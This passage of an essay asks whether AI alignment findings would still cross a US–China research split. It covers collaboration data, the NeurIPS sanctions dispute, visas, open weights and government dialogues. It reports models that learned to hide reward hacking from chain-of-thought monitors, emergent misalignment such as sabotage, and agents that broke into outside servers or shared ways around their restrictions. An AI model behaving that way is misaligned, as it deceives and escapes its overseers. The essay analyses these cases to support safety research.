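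ASPI has a stake in the debate. Its 2018 report on Australian universities' work with the Chinese military came out as Australia was starting to tighten its rules, and its analysts now treat the decline as a sign that such policies work. But the peak in ASPI's data is only a year away from 2020, when Xie and Freeman found that joint publications across all of science peaked. That gap is unsurprising because the two counts cover different fields and ASPI gives less weight to papers that also have authors in other countries.

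Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They date the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and call the years since 2022 a "strategic bifurcation". They argue that politics and industrial policy increasingly shape who works with whom. They conclude that China now publishes the most, while the United States remains more central in the collaboration network. Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that the share of joint American and Chinese publications has been declining in recent years.

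The bridges in Gallo's data may be weakening too. Between 2019 and 2024, Australia's main research council cut its funding for projects with partners in China from A$90 million to A$33 million. Britain's national funding agency says it spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. In AI research, Britain was already moving away from China, but Australia had been moving towards it. Italy has continued to deepen its scientific ties with China, which ASPI attributes partly to a shortage of research funding after the debt crisis of 2009.

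### Researchers who moved, and models that moved

Joint papers are only one form of contact. A Chinese scientist in California can read a colleague's work in Chinese, call its author and explain it to the rest of the lab. Émigrés did the same for Soviet science after 1991.

For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced 10,280 researchers with papers accepted at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading meetings. According to a summary by the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网), *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), nearly 60% of these researchers took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States, and 41% of the whole group worked in China. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022.

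Of the 60% of authors with Chinese first degrees, 69% work in China, which is about 41% of all the authors. The total share of authors who work in China is also about 41%, so nearly all of China's leading AI researchers must have earned their first degrees there. About 18% of all the authors have Chinese first degrees but work abroad, and they outnumber all the authors with American first degrees.

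That is a much larger connection than Soviet and American science ever had, and part of it is inside the leading American companies. By The Economist's count, 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. But this connection depends on people who have already moved. If a growing share of graduates stay in China, American laboratories will gradually have fewer people who know the Chinese work well.

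The number of Chinese scholars coming to the United States has also fallen since the pandemic, a decline Ganguli and MacGarvie call an "extreme drop." They expect joint papers to fall further, because scholars who visit a country tend to write papers with people there.

American and Chinese researchers also use each other's models. In January 2026 WIRED analysed more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers and found that about 3%, or roughly 150, were joint work between American and Chinese institutions, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). More than 100 papers from Chinese institutions relied on Meta's Llama models, and more than 60 by American authors used Alibaba's Qwen. So more papers used a model from the other country than had authors in both, even allowing for some overlap.

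Sharing models matters for alignment research because anyone with the same model can repeat a test. It does less to pass on tacit knowledge, because users don't need to talk to the people who built the model.

The two countries may also be starting to work on different questions. *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), reports on an index of AI research for the first quarter of 2026. In that index, researchers in mainland China concentrated most heavily on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. Universities and public institutes still do most of China's AI research, while American companies take part across more of the field. This is weak evidence of divergence, because both countries work on the popular topics. It does suggest that less popular safety problems may have American specialists but few Chinese ones.

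### What is known about safety papers

No published study appears to measure how often American and Chinese alignment papers cite each other. This would be difficult to measure because it would require deciding which papers count as alignment research and including those that researchers and companies post online without a journal, which the standard American statistics leave out.

Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and kept the lead through 2022, the last year with complete data. They count a paper with authors in all three countries once for China and once for Britain.

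Being the largest foreign partner may not mean much, though, because a large majority of American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author. "AI safety" is also a broader label than alignment research, and the same researchers might work together on making image recognition reliable but not on detecting deception in language models. The field has also changed a lot since 2022. The papers on emergent misalignment, for example, came out in 2025.

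The quick uptake of that work in Shanghai, which involved no joint authorship, is better evidence that findings still travel from West to East. Equally clear cases of Western developers changing their practice because of a Chinese safety finding are harder to find. Some may exist but be hard to trace, since companies rarely explain where their safety methods come from.

### The sanctions clause at NeurIPS

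In March 2026 American sanctions law disrupted NeurIPS. The foundation that runs the conference is American, so it has to comply with US sanctions wherever the meeting takes place. On 23 March it published its 2026 handbook, which tied paper submissions to compliance with them, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The organisers linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers more restrictions than the conference has to enforce. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that this left researchers unsure who could still submit, edit or review papers. The Chinese companies affected included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision.

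The China Computer Federation, China's main computer science society, responded on 25 March. Its statement, carried in Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026), accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange and called on Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it. The federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its directory of recommended conferences. Chinese universities use that directory in promotion decisions, so removal could have driven away many Chinese authors.

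Some researchers outside China joined in. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not referee any papers that year. Although she belonged to no listed institution, she called the policy absurd and unfair. Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, also declined to review. A scientist on the conference's organising committee wrote on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

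On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body for scientific societies, announced that it would stop accepting applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026 (*Statement*, 2026). It would spend the money on conferences in China, or on foreign ones that respected the rights of Chinese scholars. It would also no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work when researchers applied for its projects, though it would still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly. Its officials also expressed confidence that China would achieve self-reliance in advanced science, according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

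The organisers apologised the same day, blaming a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. They replaced the link with one to a list of sanctioned people and companies, and said their policy now matched those of other international conferences and of NeurIPS in earlier years. Tan welcomed the correction but still disliked "living in a world where academic publishing is subject to unilateral U.S. control."

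The Treasury dealt with a similar problem in 2004. It had ruled that journals needed government permission to edit papers from countries under American embargo, such as Iran and Cuba, and then reversed the ruling. According to Caixin Global's timeline, the Treasury then accepted ordinary peer review and copyediting, but warned that rewriting a sanctioned party's paper, or co-writing one with them, could still break the law. A cautious lawyer could easily read that as a reason to refuse such papers altogether.

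### What was left of the dispute by December

NeurIPS (2026) later cut the handbook's rule on institutions to one line, which refers readers to US State Department guidelines. An author at a listed company would have to work out alone what that means. The Chinese association does not appear to have withdrawn its funding decision.

The conference is going ahead in Sydney from 6 December, with parallel meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Researchers who cannot get an American visa can therefore attend in Sydney or Paris, though that may not be why the organisers chose three sites. The Chinese news site NetEase (网易) reports in *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) that Liu Tie-Yan will be the first invited speaker from a Chinese university or research institute. It is still unclear how many Chinese researchers followed the call to stay away.

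The clause mainly threatened two of the five conditions a finding must meet to cross a border: people on the other side must notice it and trust it. A Huawei researcher could still have posted a paper online in English for anyone to read. But NeurIPS received more than 21,500 papers in 2025, and most papers posted online get few readers. Acceptance by a leading conference persuades busy people that a paper is worth their time.

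Chinese researchers also had leverage that Soviet scientists never had. Corresponding authors in China produced 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York society, published in 2025, double the 2020 figure. American conferences and publishers can't easily do without these authors, which may help to explain why the organisers corrected the rule within four days. This leverage is greatest at meetings with many Chinese authors, but a small alignment workshop could lose its few Chinese participants without anyone outside noticing.

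### Visas and travel money

Even when a conference accepts a paper, its authors may not be able to attend. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. Chinese researchers submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and the organisers accepted 541 of them. China also had the most registered participants, with 669 to Germany's 667.

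Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese researchers in the hall than that. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, explained that visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had turned down many applicants. For the 2027 meeting in Kyoto, the organisers are considering programme changes to help more people from China take part.

The China Computer Federation had also moved this conference from the A list to the B list of its directory, but Chinese researchers still sent it thousands of papers. Leiphone concludes that people may overestimate the directory's influence. That seems right for a downgrade, but a formal call for a boycott, with funding at stake, could have a stronger effect. Many authors may also have finished their papers before the news reached them.

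The United States also still restricts the entry of some Chinese graduate students, under a presidential order from Donald Trump's first term. In the article that Phoenix summarises, Ma urges Washington to cancel the order. Visa requirements can also keep out researchers from other countries. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he has never attended NeurIPS, partly because getting an American visa takes so much effort.

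The Chinese association's decision to stop paying for NeurIPS limits travel only mildly, because universities and companies can still pay. The American academy's suspension of seminars in 1980 was a similarly partial measure.

Travel limits mostly affect whether researchers can use a finding. A researcher in Guangzhou can read a paper from Bremen, but can't watch the Bremen team run its tests or ask them in person what went wrong in earlier attempts. Visits also settle doubts, as the British team's visit did over the Soviet fusion results.

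### Joint projects, models and chips

Before working with a colleague in a rival country, researchers increasingly have to check that they are allowed to. Bucknall and his co-authors write that the usual guidance includes assessing whether someone could misuse the results, looking into a partner's military links, comparing names with sanctions lists and consulting the US Commerce Department's list of controlled items. Each step is reasonable, but together they probably strengthen the preference for partners outside China that Furnas and colleagues found.

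According to ASPI, the Biden administration also renegotiated the American agreement on scientific cooperation with China and removed provisions that encouraged ties between institutions outside government channels. The American–Soviet agreements of 1958 and 1972 mainly served to create such ties.

Export controls on models limit what the other side can obtain. In June 2026, such controls briefly took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Even short interruptions are awkward for safety research, because a team halfway through comparing several models may have to start again or leave one out.

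Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so American researchers can download Qwen or Kimi and study them for as long as they like. The strongest American models are closed, and Chinese researchers can use them only as long as the company and the government allow it. Citations show the opposite pattern, with Chinese researchers citing American work more than Americans cite Chinese work. Because of the difference in access to models, a split would probably hurt Chinese safety researchers more than American ones, unless Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

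Chip controls, including the November 2026 rules on remote access, affect whether the other side can use a finding. They matter little for experiments on small models, but a laboratory short of chips could not use a method that requires training a large model many times, with and without a safety measure.

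## Which alignment findings would still cross a split?

A split would harm some kinds of alignment research much more than others. Chip controls could stop a Chinese laboratory from using a training method that needs thousands of chips, but make no difference to a warning about a training mistake, which may take only a paragraph to explain. The method may also need people who have already made it work.

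### A warning that needs little more than publication

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning.

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them by scoring their answers, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can sometimes score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program may make it print the results the tests expect without doing the calculation.

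Models often plan a cheat openly in their reasoning, where a monitoring program can catch it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers usually score only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. A developer who sees such a plan may want to penalise it, and Google's accident is evidence of what that penalty would do.

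Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the answers associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

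Suppose that the model cheated 1,000 times in some set of tasks at the start, and that cheating grew by the same 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Cheats not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| All cheats | 1,000 | 1,260 |

These totals are rough, because the 26% measures signs of cheating rather than confirmed cheats. Still, a developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen them fall by more than half and concluded that the penalty was working, even though cheating had probably become more common and hidden cheating had roughly quadrupled.

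Google found that mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This is one small experiment, but OpenAI had already published a similar warning. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi's blog post about the paper, reports OpenAI's finding that models under enough of this pressure learn to hide their intentions and still cheat a great deal.

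Companies can know about this danger and still make the mistake. Anthropic did so more than once, as Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Redwood adds that if a company uses such a model's reasoning to start training the next one, the new model may inherit some of the concealment. A company that trained on a competitor's reasoning could presumably pass the problem to its own model in the same way.

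Google's warning easily meets the five conditions. The company released it in English on an open website, and bloggers wrote about it within days. A developer in Hangzhou can act on it without Google's chips, data or models by checking whether its grading program can see the reasoning and, if so, hiding it. Anyone who doubts Google's account can train a small open-weight model with and without the penalty and compare the results.

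### Methods and tools that are harder to copy

Inoculation prompting, a training method from 2025, is easy to describe but harder to test. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a model learned to cheat on the company's real coding exercises, a behaviour called reward hacking, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. To limit this spread, a developer adds an instruction to the exercises that cheating is acceptable there, and removes it after training. The model may still learn to cheat on the exercises, but the bad behaviour spreads less to other situations. Other researchers released code for the method in October 2025 and tried it on small open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

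A Chinese engineer could copy the instruction in a minute, but finding out whether it works in large-scale training would take much longer. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's original finding with open American models. The models consistently learned to cheat, but they did not consistently go on to misbehave in other ways. A team that can't reliably reproduce that wider misbehavior can't properly test whether the instruction prevents it.

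The British researchers had open access to Anthropic's paper, but they lacked its models and training exercises, and perhaps some tacit knowledge of how to run them. A Chinese team would lack the same things, and after a split it could not ask Anthropic about them. Ding's distinction between simple and complex nuclear safety methods fits this case well, because the instruction is as easy to copy as a seatbelt, but the evidence that it works depends on the system around it.

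Interpretability tools, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, are also only partly portable. In May 2025 Anthropic released code for circuit tracing. To use this method, a researcher first trains a substitute for part of the model, built from units that are easier to understand than the originals. The program then diagrams which units influenced which others in producing a particular answer.

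The released code works on small open-weight models, so a student in Beijing can use it as easily as one in Boston. But each new model needs its own substitute, and training one for a very large model takes a lot of computing power. Reading the diagrams takes practice too. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the diagrams for a prompt of only tens of words. People usually learn this sort of skill by sitting next to someone who has it, and a split would make that difficult.

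### Methods that have already crossed

Chinese developers have adopted Western alignment methods for years. Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to make models harmless. The model judges possible answers against a written list of principles, and training favours the answers it judges better. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had used this approach to train its V3 model, and credited it with raising the model's scores on subjective evaluations, which measure how good the answers seem to a reader. DeepSeek described the benefit as better quality, not greater safety.

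Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, spread in a similar way. American and British researchers developed it partly as a safety technique, and Alibaba reported using it on the first Qwen models in 2023. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improves a model's performance, which probably explains why it spread so fast. A method that made models safer but had no commercial benefit would spread only if developers cared enough about safety to use it or regulators required it.

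Borrowing from China is also well documented, mostly among researchers rather than companies. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built a filter for harmful conversations and tested it partly on two sets of examples from Peking University. Alignment researchers have since made DeepSeek's V4 Pro the main subject of a study on why models cheat at tasks, and published their test environments. The examples and the model were both free to download, so the researchers didn't need any contact with the people who made them.

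### Tests for dangerous capabilities

In November 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on them. A foreign reader has more reason to believe such a report than a company's assessment of its own product, although DeepSeek still chose the assessor and paid for the work.

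The results of a test for dangerous capabilities are easier to share across a border than the test itself. To check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions about the difficult steps and an answer key, neither of which they can safely publish. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that the line between testing for a capability and building it can be fine. He would share techniques that add much more safety than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He thinks Americans would want even their adversaries to adopt a technique like that.

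Sheehan's rule is sensible, but it requires measuring both effects before sharing the technique. Safety has no unit comparable to a coding test score, and a technique that gives one developer a 2% gain might give a larger one to a developer that starts further behind. Officials would have to estimate, and their estimates would depend on how much they distrust the rival. Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing if direct exchange is too risky. Bucknall and colleagues think that two less sensitive areas may suit rivals best, namely shared protocols and research into ways to verify claims about AI systems.

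American testers can download an open-weight Chinese model and run secret questions on it without showing them to anyone in China. Chinese testers can do the same with American open-weight models, but to test a closed one they have to send their questions to the developer's servers.

### Reports of accidents

Incident reports are usually easy to understand, but they depend heavily on someone's willingness to publish them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during testing. Google had been one of the few AI developers not to have disclosed such a lapse. Any laboratory that tests models for hacking skill would want to know how a test had reached real computers.

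Companies are not always the first to disclose an incident. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* how researchers outside OpenAI found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were only supposed to look things up online, but in mid-June they worked out how to post messages and used them to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe OpenAI found out at the time, because the posts fell sharply a day later. OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after the researchers had described it, and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases.

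Medvedev pieced together the Kyshtym explosion in a similar way, from traces that the people responsible had left in public. An agent that breaks into someone else's website or floods it with messages leaves evidence with a third party. If an agent misbehaves only on its developer's computers, outsiders have nothing to find, so a split would be most likely to hide those accidents.

The victim of an accident may also report it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thorbecke writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that the episode drew attention on both sides of the Pacific. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company had kept quiet.

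### What counts as a safe model?

American and Chinese researchers may agree on how to test a model while disagreeing on what it should do. A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to check that a model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. An American company could use the same two measures. But the first risk on the Chinese standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values", and Sheehan notes that many parts of China's regulation conflict with American ideas of free speech.

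In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a test of DeepSeek's models. It found that they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. American officials treated this as a defect, but a Chinese regulator might well see a defect in a model that contradicted the party. The center also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, twelve times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. DeepSeek has good reason to fix that, but a Chinese reader who sees the political complaint first may dismiss the rest as propaganda.

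Language makes the confusion worse because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A document about AI *anquan* may deal with censorship, stolen data or models that escape human control. If a translation always uses "safety", an American looking for alignment research could easily download a guide to filtering political content.

Chinese and American concerns may be moving closer together. Thorbecke cites Concordia's annual report, which finds that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems say to what they do, as companies deploy more agents. The two countries will probably still disagree about which goals a model should serve, but they have less room to disagree about whether an agent should break into a hospital's computers.

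Suspicion could still keep Chinese officials from using a sound American finding. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. According to Thorbecke, Washington has made this fear more credible by citing national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

### The six kinds compared

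| Kind of finding | Example from 2025 or 2026 | Hardest condition to meet | What would cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from a training run | Google's penalty on written reasoning | Release | Nearly everything, once published |
| Training method with code | Inoculation prompting | Use | The method, but less of the evidence that it works on large models |
| Interpretability tool | Anthropic's circuit tracing | Use | The code, but less of the skill |
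| Test for dangerous capabilities | Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek | Release of the questions | The result, if readers trust the tester |
| Incident report | Gemini's break-ins at three companies | Release | Nearly everything, if someone admits the accident |
| Judgement about values | China's list of content risks | Agreement with its aims, a kind of trust | The text, but rarely the judgement |

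A rival without the necessary tacit knowledge and equipment can make only limited use of a training method or an interpretability tool. A warning or an incident report can cross a split if a company decides to publish it, which it can do without its rival's help.

### Preprints, translation and open weights

Findings now move between the United States and China through three channels that Cold War scientists lacked. The first is the preprint, a paper posted online before journal review. A Soviet institute waited six months on average for a copied Western journal, and the US Air Force translated Ufimtsev's book nine years after it appeared in Moscow. A preprint can reach readers in both countries the day it is finished.

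The sheer number of preprints makes any one finding harder to notice. Thorbecke, citing Concordia's figures, reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI systems rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. An American team that once skimmed all of them may now have to choose which to read.

Journalists help select which findings reach readers abroad. In November 2026 the American news site Axios reported that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep new models inside the companies or even pause training. 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧*, relayed the story to Chinese readers on the technology site Leiphone. The summary above the article said that reinforcement learning can teach models to exploit scoring rules and even manipulate evaluations. A Chinese engineer who reads no English-language papers could have learned of the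 problem that way.

Automatic translation would also help findings cross a split. Coleman paid his translators $4 per thousand words, so a 10,000-word article cost $40 in 1950s dollars. A language model can translate an article that long in minutes, usually for less than a dollar. The American Institute of Physics had to decide in advance which Soviet journals were worth translating, but nobody has to do that for Chinese journals now.

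Cheap translation mostly lets researchers on each side read the other's work, but translation errors matter more for some findings than others. Readers can check a translated training method by running its code, but they can't check an incident report that way, and confusing "the model tried to" with "the model was able to" could change the report's meaning. New technical terms are also hard to translate, as Gordin expected.

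Open-weight models are the third way findings could cross a split, and the best ones are Chinese. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists ten key releases from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine came from Chinese companies, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index of capabilities. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No stronger open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

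Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar gap of about four months when it compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. A researcher in Boston can therefore study a model about as capable as the best anyone could use three or four months ago. That is a short delay by Cold War standards.

Capability scores don't measure alignment, though, and two models with the same score may misbehave in different ways. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a new kind of deception appears first in a private model, outsiders won't be able to study it in an open-weight model until months later, and only if it appears there too.

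Open weights also reveal little about how a model was trained. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included full information about its training data. Researchers can study how such a model behaves, but they can't trace a fault to the examples that caused it. Google's finding concerned events during training, so studying a finished model would not have revealed it. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for models released with their data and code, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. These models are better suited to studying how training goes wrong, but they are usually much weaker.

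The supply of Chinese weights depends on commercial and political choices. *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, argues that openness keeps AI from remaining in the hands of corporate giants, a sign of official approval for now. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Either government could change its mind, and Chinese companies might stop publishing weights if they caught up and had more to lose by giving them away.

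### What companies keep to themselves

A safety finding can't reach a rival country if the company that made it keeps it private. Chinese developers publish little about the safety of their models. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests in private.

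Thorbecke reports a better-sounding figure from Concordia, that five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results alongside at least one release in the past year. The two counts are compatible, because a company that published results for one model out of thirty counts as a success for Concordia and as one in thirty for SemiAnalysis. Many of the 857 releases may also be small variants of one another, and a company would see little need to publish a separate test for each. Even so, an American looking for safety results on a particular Chinese model would usually find none from its developer.

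American companies publish more, but they also limit what their employees can share. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

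The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

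Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it meant. The researchers may have passed on something that would have helped a competitor or an attacker, or the company may have used a broad rule to remove critics. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have reason to be more careful about sharing, especially where the rules are unclear.

The dispute bears on warnings like Google's. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists Korbak and Balesni as its first two authors, and the work Balesni describes aimed to protect the readable reasoning that Google's penalty had damaged. If sharing such work with an American competitor or an invited evaluator can end in a dispute about sensitive information, few employees would risk sending it to a laboratory in Shanghai. Most would wait for the company to publish it, which companies sometimes do, as Google did.

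### A partial split and a complete one

Suppose that papers, code and open-weight models kept moving between the two countries, but visa restrictions, sanctions and suspicion stopped nearly all travel and joint work. Google's warning would still reach Chinese developers, and both sides could still read published incident reports. Researchers in either country could still run circuit tracing on Qwen. Most of Hu and colleagues' work in Shanghai on emergent misalignment would still be possible.

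The losses would come slowly and might not show up in downloads or preprints for a year or two. It would be harder to learn to read circuit diagrams or set up a large training run without working beside someone who had done it. Fewer people would know both communities well enough to point out an important paper, as Soviet émigrés did after 1991. Small alignment experiments and published code might follow the pattern of mathematics, where ideas spread without their authors moving. The largest training runs have more in common with laboratory biology, where having the author nearby seems to have mattered.

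In a complete split, with neither papers nor models crossing, each side would keep the models it had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December 2026, and the same copy would be 458 days behind a year later. Americans would still have Ergo, which was 177 days behind, so they would at first lose about three months of progress in the open models they could study. Chinese researchers would have Kimi and its successors, but they would lose access to American closed models and to published warnings from companies that have often met problems first.

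Some findings would still cross a split. Files are easy to copy, and researchers in France or Japan who work with both sides could pass papers on. A large accident in which an AI agent broke into foreign computers would be hard to hide, as Chernobyl was once its fallout set off alarms in Sweden. But deliberate copying would probably favour capability research over safety research, much as the US Air Force's translators favoured weapons science.

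Each side would also rediscover some findings. OpenAI and Google both observed that penalizing suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its cheating, so a Chinese laboratory might well find the same. But this problem is unusually easy to miss, because the obvious evidence of cheating disappears as the hidden cheating grows. A laboratory that had never heard the warning could apply the penalty, see fewer suspicious words and believe that its model had improved. It would discover the hidden cheating only by comparing the model's reasoning with its actions, and without the warning it would have less reason to do so.

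## Could organised dialogues keep safety findings moving?

A developer that doesn't know its model has a fault won't go looking for a rival's warning about it. Regular talks could bring such warnings to its attention and let companies share findings in private that they won't publish. Some existing talks between Americans and Chinese are between officials, and others are unofficial dialogues whose members don't speak for their governments.

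### Scientists who meet for a few days

Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Western and Chinese computer scientists together for meetings that last a few days and end with a published joint statement. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group met in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues report that participants in Venice identified research on how to check claims about AI systems as something rivals could do together.

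In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers from eleven countries, including the United States and China. They drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links existing Chinese universities and institutes, so foreign safety institutes now have a Chinese counterpart to approach.

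These meetings probably help most with the fourth condition for a finding to cross a border, which is that people notice and trust it. A professor who has spent three days arguing with a colleague from Beijing is more likely to read that colleague's next paper. A joint statement records that both sides take a risk seriously, but it isn't a safety finding that a developer could use to repair a model.

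The dialogues resemble the Pugwash conferences, where American scientists told Soviet ones about coded locks for nuclear weapons. Scientists could pass on a simple idea there, but they could not teach anyone to build a complex device. The Singapore Consensus is closer to the International Geophysical Year, when scientists agreed on what to observe and then made the observations separately. Little joint fieldwork followed, and the Singapore Consensus, as a list of research priorities, doesn't fund joint work either.

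### The talks between governments

The leaders of the United States and China first discussed AI in 2023, when Joe Biden spoke about it with Xi Jinping. Officials met in Geneva in 2024 and planned to continue, but the 2026 talks started afresh under a different arrangement.

| Date | Meeting | Publicly announced result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Plans for more talks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons |
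| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators, then Trump and Xi, in the United States | A first session, and agreement on a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans will take part in military decisions that use AI |

The September session took place during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesman for China's commerce ministry calling the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken about the talks more than any other American official.

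The White House promised another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders' meeting on 19 November produced a narrower result. Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

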